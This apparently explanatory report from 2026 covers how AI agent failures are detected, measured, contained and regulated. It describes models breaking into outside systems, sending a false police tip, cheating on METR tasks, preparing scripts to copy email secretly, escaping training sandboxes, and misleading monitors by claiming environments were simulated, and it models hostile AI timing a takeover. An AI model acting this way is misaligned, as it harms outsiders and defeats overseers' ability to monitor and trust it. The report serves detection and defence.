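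| Medicare portal | Files closed to the public | Unclear | Files opened | Unclear |

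## How are failures found, and how long does it take?

When an agent breaks into somebody's database, its transcript (the record of its reasoning and actions) usually shows the break-in, but somebody has to read the transcript to find it. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July 2026, about three months after the earliest of the break-ins it reported that month. Until then, neither the company nor its testing partner had noticed any of them.

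Developers can find failures by testing a model before release, repeating runs under varied conditions, monitoring agents as they work and searching old transcripts. Outsiders sometimes report failures to them. Each method tends to miss a different kind of failure.

### Tests before release

A test can reveal a fault before anyone relies on the model, but only if the testers think of a situation that triggers it. In a September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic (2026) admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It regularly ran hacking exercises, but never one that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within the permitted area.

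Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise along these lines. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The fault was therefore common under these conditions, and earlier tests had missed it because they never created those conditions. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how worrying that is, because the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right that it was. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

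### Repeating a run

A single run can make a model look better or worse than it is. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, which made it the best behaved of the three models in the July report. To test whether it would stop reliably, Anthropic restarted it from different points in the transcript. In most of the new runs, the model kept attacking, so the original decision to stop may have been luck.

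Investigators can also change the evidence before they restart the model. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions about permission would probably help with Opus 4.7's fault, but Mythos 5's looks harder to fix that way.

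This method works best after someone has found a suspicious run. Rewording a routine task a hundred times won't reveal how an agent behaves when the task is impossible.

### Watching agents as they work

A live monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

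Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its own incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking filter from one of its products would have blocked all three incidents in the July report. But Anthropic built the new monitors after the incidents, so they may do worse on a failure nobody has seen yet.

Another kind of monitor reads the model's reasoning after the event. Anthropic found that this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Access to an agent's reasoning usually helps a reviewer, but here it made the monitor easier to mislead.

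One possible remedy is to have a second monitor judge the evidence without reading the agent's explanation. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in isolation, and they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the original had been during the attack, when it had hundreds of steps of its own argument in front of it.

Monitoring also depends on how people respond to alerts. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the run continue.

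### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company had an AI agent do the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only in August, while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems.

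Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read those, so Anthropic had Claude read them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents again shows that the search works to some extent, but four is a small sample. A search that catches a share s of serious incidents will catch all four with probability s⁴. That probability is 5% when s is about 0.47, so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a search that misses about half of serious incidents. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by planting a few hundred realistic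 failures among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

A search also finds only what people set it to look for. The first scan would have missed harm that left no trace of internet access, such as a false report to a user. Other incidents came to light later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or bypassed restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact.

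### When outsiders might notice

One of the forms was a tip to the police. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it on 18 July 2026 to a Philadelphia website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty. It was interacting with randomly chosen websites as part of an automated test. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not specifically prohibit submitting forms.

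A spam filter caught an AI model's false homicide tip before it reached investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police learned about the tip from Anthropic in October. The filter kept a false lead from the police, but it also removed their best chance of noticing that something was wrong.

Outsiders are good at spotting visible damage. Jason Lemkin knew that Replit's agent had deleted his database, and a volunteer programmer became suspicious of the code that Mythos 5 wanted approved. Outsiders are much less likely to notice an agent that reads private files without changing anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare portal breach might not have been discovered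 if OpenAI had not emailed the government about it.

Even someone who notices an intrusion may not know that an AI system was responsible. The developer has the transcripts, while the victim has only its own server logs, so most investigations need information from both.

### How long the companies took

The table gives the dates for incidents in 2026 whose timing is reasonably clear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer disclosed it | Event to disclosure |
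|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September, publicly | About 8 months |
| Anthropic's other three break-ins | From April | Review began 23 July | 30 July, publicly | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agent opens Medicare files | 18 June | August | 10 September, to Australia | 84 days |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to the police | 81 days |
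| OpenAI's agent prepares scripts to copy email | 17 October | Date not given | 18 November, publicly | 32 days |

The Medicare dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The access took place on 19 June in Australian time, which makes the delay 83 days. Google reportedly took about four months to confirm a May breach, though a company may know about an incident long before confirming it.

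The delays had different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to tell the police, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but at least 29 more days passed before it emailed the government, using a publicly available address. Better searches would have shortened the time to discovery in both cases, while reporting sooner after discovery needed only a decision to do so. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

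The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it contains only incidents that somebody has found. Any break-in from January that is still unnoticed has already gone undetected for longer than most of those listed. OpenAI is still looking for incidents in a review of past tests that goes back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the review involves 50 petabytes of logs and that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations.

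Publishing quickly also risks drawing conclusions too early. Anthropic published its first account a week after it began its review, and described the break-ins as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, after weeks of further experiments, it revised this view. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It also found that Mythos 5's answers about possible harm depended on whether the model thought an outside observer would see them.

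A company can avoid this problem by reporting the event first and the explanation later. An affected organisation urgently needs to know which systems the agent reached and when, and investigators can often find this in the logs within days. Explaining why the agent acted as it did takes longer and requires more material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. These records help investigators distinguish causes in the system itself, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings, such as a prompt injection, and from errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. Developers also need to keep the records long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts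 after six months, it could not have found the January incident in August.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the storage company tests its agent n times and sees no wrongful deletions. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

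The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The company therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

This assumes that the company would notice every failure. If its checks catch only a share s of them, then:

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

| Runs with no failure found | Upper bound if checks catch every failure | Upper bound if checks catch half |
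|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for very small samples. The Princeton team attempted each task five times, and an agent that fails almost half the time could still produce five clean runs. If checks catch only half of all failures, the company needs 60,000 clean runs to establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

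If the company finds one wrongful deletion in 30,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000. The company would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back down to 1 in 10,000.

More runs also don't help if none of them includes the situation that causes the failure. An agent that always deletes databases nobody has written to for a month will pass every test on 30,000 servers where every database is in daily use. The bound applies only to jobs like the ones in the test, so the company should draw its test cases at random from its real work and then deliberately add rare situations.

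When a test does find failures, the company can estimate a rate, with a margin of error. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. With r = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14%.

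That interval applies only to the conditions of those tests, and may be too narrow even for them. The formula assumes independent runs, but some of the institute's agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so one failure could make another more likely.

### When cheating changes the score

Measurement can also go wrong when the model's behavior is visible but it isn't clear how to count it. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

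METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. That may be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

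METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. It also thinks that the prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats. The runs might still be useful to an operator, because a high rate of cheating is a reason to check the model's work, whatever its horizon.

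The evaluation also shows a limit of outside testing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

By mid-2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogued 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Of the 44, 25 involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every case.

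That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never caught or did not report.

The catalogue also depends heavily on who publishes what. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from OpenAI. Anthropic had published more individual cases in enough detail for METR to use, though its models might also misbehave more often than OpenAI's.

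OpenAI now has a public list of its own, to which it has added cases in batches, including four in one announcement and six in another. The list is no guide to how often its models misbehave, because the number of published cases depends on at least four things:

published cases = number of runs × failure rate × share detected × share published

Suppose two companies each run a million jobs. The first company's agents fail in 100 of them, and it detects 80 of those failures and publishes 40. The second company's agents fail in 500, but it detects only 50 and publishes five. A customer who compared the published lists would choose the second company, even though its agents fail five times as often. Similarly, a sudden increase in reports may mean that agents have become worse, that more people use them, or that a company has searched its logs for the first time.

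Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that the company had not addressed the question. A count would be useful, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs and an estimate of how many cases the company's monitoring misses.

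METR finds Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring found them and the company shared them, which suggests to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If future models show far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to evade detection. The worry is reasonable, but the models may also just be better. To tell the difference, a company has to know how good its detection is. It can measure this by planting known failures and having people read a random sample of runs in full.

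## How can failures be contained, and what do governments ask for?

Containment limits the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a failure, so it has to be in place before the agent starts work. A company that discovers within an hour that an agent has wrongly deleted a database may still have lost the data for good. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, bases its framework for AI incidents on the premise that "incidents are inevitable". It evaluates AI systems partly on how well people can observe and contain them. It also warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than it needs to.

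### When nobody is trying to cause harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as the easier part of the problem because a mistake has no adversary behind it. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI systems' mistakes as on people's. They leave mistakes out of most of the paper because they also think severe harm is much more likely to come from misuse or from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions.

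Shah and colleagues base their confidence on existing precautions. Organisations that expect attacks have defences against deliberate harm, which should also stop accidents, and industries where accidents are the main danger have safety engineering. They see two main exceptions. An AI system doing research might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy a system despite the risk because they are competing with one another.

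This argument concerns only "severe" harm, which here means significant harm to humanity, so it offers little reassurance to a company that could lose its customer records. Shah and colleagues also define "mistake" narrowly. They call a harmful output a mistake only if the system did not know it would cause harm the developer didn't intend, and they count almost anything present in the model or its training as knowledge, even if the model can't put it into words. By this definition, a system that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody had told it about the funeral, but flattery learned from users' ratings is misalignment.

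The storage agent makes a mistake in this sense if it deletes a live database because the company gave it an out-of-date inventory, but it is misaligned if it deletes the database because training taught it to produce tidy reports. Much of the behaviour in the 2026 incidents, such as paying fees from a stranger's wallet, is probably misalignment. For misaligned models, Shah and colleagues propose better training, backed by access controls and monitoring that treat the model as "an untrusted insider".

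Even for true mistakes, the comparison with people has limits. Shah and colleagues note that an AI system may lack information a person in the same job would have. Doctors, for example, often pass on important details in conversation, so an agent that sees only the digital records may make a poor decision. Tests reveal this problem only if they leave out the same information.

Precautions also help less when the same problem can make them all fail, such as an out-of-date inventory that both the agent and its reviewers rely on. A person working from that inventory might notice the error after deleting one database, while an agent running on hundreds of servers could make the same mistake on all of them within minutes.

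### Limiting what an error can damage

Shah and colleagues recommend making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions before they take effect, and deploying them in stages. The storage company can use these measures, along with older software engineering practices, to limit the damage.

The company can start with narrow permissions. For example, the agent may need to see files on every server but delete them only in the archive. Permissions usually belong to an account, even though what the agent is authorized to do depends on its task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may have permission to compare offers but not to place an order. The company can match permissions to the task more closely by granting new ones for each job and withdrawing them afterwards.

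Reversible actions are safer than permanent ones. The company could have the agent move files to a holding area for 30 days before they are deleted. This frees storage space later, and it works only if somebody notices the error within 30 days. It also can't undo a leak, because a customer's address can't be made private again once a stranger has seen it. A person should approve actions that can't be reversed, such as sending out customer data, before the agent takes them.

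Shah and colleagues use the term "shield" for a system that checks that an action is safe before the AI system carries it out. A shield helped keep equipment within safe operating limits when an AI system controlled cooling in data centres. It works well there because engineers can write down the safe temperatures. The storage company could use a shield to block the deletion of any database that a customer has used in the past 90 days. It would struggle to write one against misleading reports, because no simple rule separates a misleading report from a merely incomplete one.

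Gradual release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. The company could run the agent on ten servers before giving it a thousand, much as self-driving car developers test their cars in increasingly demanding settings. The trial has to last long enough for unusual conditions to arise, such as a database going unused for a month.

The company can then decide how much the agent may do on its own based on how reliably it has performed each kind of task. It needs to measure consistency as well as average accuracy, since the Princeton team found that accuracy can rise much faster than consistency. An agent that has reliably compressed old logs might do that job alone but still need approval to delete anything.

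Finally, the company needs a plan for stopping the agent. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises working out in advance which systems a company can isolate without breaking its service, and the consequences of doing nothing. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a US government workshop raised this problem and called for more attention to withdrawing an agent's login credentials.

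### Ten errors a day

Suppose the storage agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 95% of them right, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Then:

errors left = actions × error rate × share that reviewers miss

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10

Whether ten errors a day are acceptable depends on what they cost. Suppose the agent saves the company $3,000 a day in staff time.

| The ten errors | Daily cost | Daily result |
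|---|---|---|
| Ten misplaced files, at $5 each | $50 | $2,950 gained |
| Ten wrong reports, at $200 each | $2,000 | $1,000 gained |
| Nine misplaced files and one lost database, at $50,000 | $50,045 | $47,045 lost |

The agent's reliability is the same in every row. Raising it to 99% would cut its errors to two a day, but the company would still lose money if an error destroyed a database every few days.

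The company can often do more by changing which actions people review. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily actions are irreversible and the agent's 50 daily errors are spread evenly across all actions, so it makes one irreversible error a day. Reviewers who spend a minute on every action need almost 17 hours a day, and at an 80% catch rate they miss one irreversible error every five days. If they instead spend ten minutes on each irreversible action and ignore the rest, they need only three hours and 20 minutes. If this closer review catches 95% of errors, they miss one irreversible error every 20 days. About 49 errors a day go unreviewed, but the company can undo those it notices in time.

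This works only if the company correctly identifies the irreversible actions. It also assumes that the agent doesn't look for ways around the review. In the summer of 2026, developers had to contain agents that did look for ways around their limits.

### Why developers stopped training, and why they started again

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters for work that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It gradually resumed this work as it improved its security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

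OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. The company was also cautious because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published the post.

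OpenAI introduced stronger isolation, designed so that breaking into one part of the research environment would not be enough to reach the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

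The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after it first raised suspicion. The harmful package that Mythos 5 published during an Anthropic test was online for about that long and ran on 15 systems. An automatic stop would be faster, but it would interrupt more harmless work.

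The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. It published its reasons on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few connections to outside services, such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network and decided to train its leading models with no internet access until it has adequate safeguards. These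 models now practise on a stored copy of the web.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company also said its agents had found no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that monitors would detect, and the claim comes from the company that wanted to resume training.

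The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

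Cutting off the internet makes it harder for a model in training to reach outsiders, whatever the model is trying to do, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. On 17 October, just over two weeks after training resumed, an OpenAI research agent prepared scripts for secretly copying email. The scripts never ran, and automated monitoring found them, so containment worked in that case. But customers' agents often need the live internet, and a model may behave differently there than it did on stored pages.

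OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had never exceeded its scope in OpenAI's own test. This change between versions is a good reason to repeat safety tests on every new model, including minor updates. Anthropic said in August that it had taken similar steps, halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

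The companies set their own conditions for restarting. Eurasia Review's article proposes a stricter standard. A developer would have to show that it had withdrawn the agent's access, inspected the environment, reproduced the original failure if that was safe, and tested the new controls against a comparable challenge. OpenAI's exercise covers much of this, but reproducing the September escape may be harder. The Straits Times attributes the escape to a configuration error, but a Russian news report on the announcement says OpenAI could not establish the exact route.

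### Ten practices from three US agencies

On 16 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. As ExecutiveGov explains, this is now the executive branch's official term for artificial intelligence, so it doesn't mean the systems surpass people at everything.

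The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as particularly concerned about unreleased agents that have "reduced safeguards". The agents in the Hugging Face attack fit this description.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and so compromise explicit or implicit limits that the operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. They define a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

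An article in the National Law Review contrasts control incidents, in which an AI system causes the harm, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. An agent could move machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or make a payment.

The ten practices follow the five stages of managing an incident.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
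|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation. | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills; have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Watch the model, its software, its computers and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the activity. | Keep the model and its records; stop affected agents automatically; withdraw credentials |
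| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Rebuild from trusted copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through |

The agencies assume that agents will often find and exploit errors in how people have set up the controls, so they don't treat failures as simple mistakes. OpenAI's red-teaming supports this assumption. The agencies therefore recommend placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They also recommend treating a model's output as a possible attack on the program that monitors it.

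Some of the advice is specific to AI. When models help to investigate an incident, the agencies recommend cross-checking the findings with models from another family, since copies of the same model may miss the same things. They also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that a developer resuming training after an incident should avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. Shah and colleagues also warn that training a model on a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide its bad behaviour.

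Several of the 2026 cases fit the new definitions. The Philadelphia police tip was an unauthorised message to outsiders, and the word "implicit" matters there because nobody had specifically told the model not to submit forms. The email scripts look like a near miss, because they never ran. The case is less clear if the storage agent deletes a live database that it mistakes for an old copy, using permissions the company gave it for deleting files. The agent would be following its instructions but getting a fact wrong, and the definition is better suited to agents that exceed their limits.

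NIST may address those errors later. MeriTalk reports that the agency plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. A NIST report published in March (NIST, 2026) had already found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems in use.

### Outsiders and planted instructions

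The guidance is written for the organisation running the agent, although many of the people harmed in 2026 ran no agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, estimates that about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The co-founder has a commercial interest in security advice, but the guidance does have a gap here. Under its eighth practice, developers should notify affected organisations, but it gives those organisations little advice on what to do next.

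Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 84 days, so a department with that policy would have had six days to save its records. Google took about four months to confirm another case, by which time the records could already have been gone. Outside organisations can keep their logs for longer, but they still depend on the developer to search promptly.

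The TechRadar article also criticises the guidance for leaving out identity monitoring, which tracks the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses. The affected organisation often holds records of this activity, and the agent has less opportunity to alter them. Under the agencies' advice, a developer would withdraw the credentials it controls, but other organisations would still have to find and revoke any access the agent had gained to their accounts.

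The agencies also exclude actions directed by an adversary. If a stranger hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The same applies to a model that someone has deliberately altered to misbehave. This exclusion is sensible because investigators need to look for an attacker in these cases and for a fault in the agent in a control incident, and ordinary cybersecurity procedures already deal with attackers.

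The distinction is less useful at the start of an investigation, when investigators may not know why the agent acted. A company whose files have leaked needs the same immediate response either way. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instruction has also failed to keep to its task, even though someone else caused the failure. If companies record only control incidents, they could overlook a weakness that attackers will use again.

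Attacks by groups of agents are even harder to classify. At OpenAI, some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after other agents encouraged them. The operator had not instructed them to attack, and it is unclear whether another of the operator's agents counts as an "adversarial source". A practical solution would be to record every unauthorised action in the same way and add the cause once investigators have established it.

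Eurasia Review's article proposes a standard record along these lines. It would include the agent's task and tools, the action that went too far, the evidence, how people detected and contained it, the effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended. Keeping good records would cost money, and smaller research groups might need shared templates and testing facilities. Records can also contain private information, and the National Law Review's article advises companies to work out before an incident how they can follow the agencies' advice on preserving evidence and still meet their own privacy duties.

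### Which duties are binding?

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from its May workshop, distinguishes sharing information from reporting incidents. Developers, researchers and governments share information continually to learn from one another. An incident report is a formal notification to a government body about an event that meets a set definition. The agencies' ten practices encourage both but create no new legal duty. Companies must still obey existing laws on reporting cybersecurity incidents.

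Some AI laws do require reports.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding and in force | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Binding and in force | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
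| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The US agencies' ten practices | Voluntary | Share control incidents and near misses with the agencies |

The binding rules cover fewer kinds of failure than the voluntary ones. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that read private files without hurting anyone would probably not qualify, nor would most near misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways, since it includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, but it still requires actual harm or a breach.

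Audit duties are weaker than reporting duties. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them and document the results, but does not generally require them to hire an outside auditor. California requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to commission an audit.

The White House accord of 29 September goes further, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

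Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. The National Law Review's article predicts that courts will use the ten practices to judge whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A company that ignored the practices might then have to explain why after an accident. That would give customers some leverage, but a volunteer programmer or a police department with no contract would first have to learn that an agent was responsible.

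## Do today's failures prepare us for more capable systems?

If the storage agent deletes a live database and the company can restore it, the company has discovered a fault with little harm. The discovery is less useful if the next version fails in a different way, or if nobody acts on it. OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as a "warning shot" for itself and the world, meaning a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that alerts people to a larger danger. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such warnings will come early enough and whether anyone will use them well.

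### The most overconfident system attacks first

titotal makes the optimistic case. Suppose that some future AI systems are hostile and secretly preparing to seize power. Each has to guess when it will be strong enough, which means predicting how all of humanity would respond. It can't wait forever, because people might discover it or a stronger rival might replace it. The first attack will therefore come from the system that most underestimates the task. It will probably fail, and people will then know about the danger.

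In titotal's main simulation, 1,000 hostile systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need for a good chance of winning, say 80%. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years. Each system attacks when its estimated time is up. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, although about two thirds of the estimates are within two years of the right answer.

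We can check this without a simulation. If F(t) is the chance that one system's estimate is below t years, and there are N systems, then:

chance that nobody has attacked by year t = (1 − F(t))ᴺ

At year 5, F(t) is about 0.6%, so a single system would almost certainly still be waiting, but the chance that all 1,000 are still waiting is only 0.2%. The same formula gives the results for smaller groups.

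| Hostile systems | Most likely time of first attack | Chance it comes at least 4 years too soon | Chance it does not come too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 7.2 years | 21% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.5 years | 7% | 12.5% |

With ten systems, the first attack still nearly always comes too early, but usually by about three years instead of six. With three systems, there is a one in eight chance that the first attacker has prepared for long enough. titotal's own runs gave similar results, with a peak at about 7.5 years for ten systems.

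An early attack also isn't necessarily weak. The simulation sets the chance of winning at 80% after ten years but doesn't specify it for earlier years. If a system already has a 50% chance of winning after eight years, an attack two years too soon gives little useful warning.

### How many independent attackers would there be?

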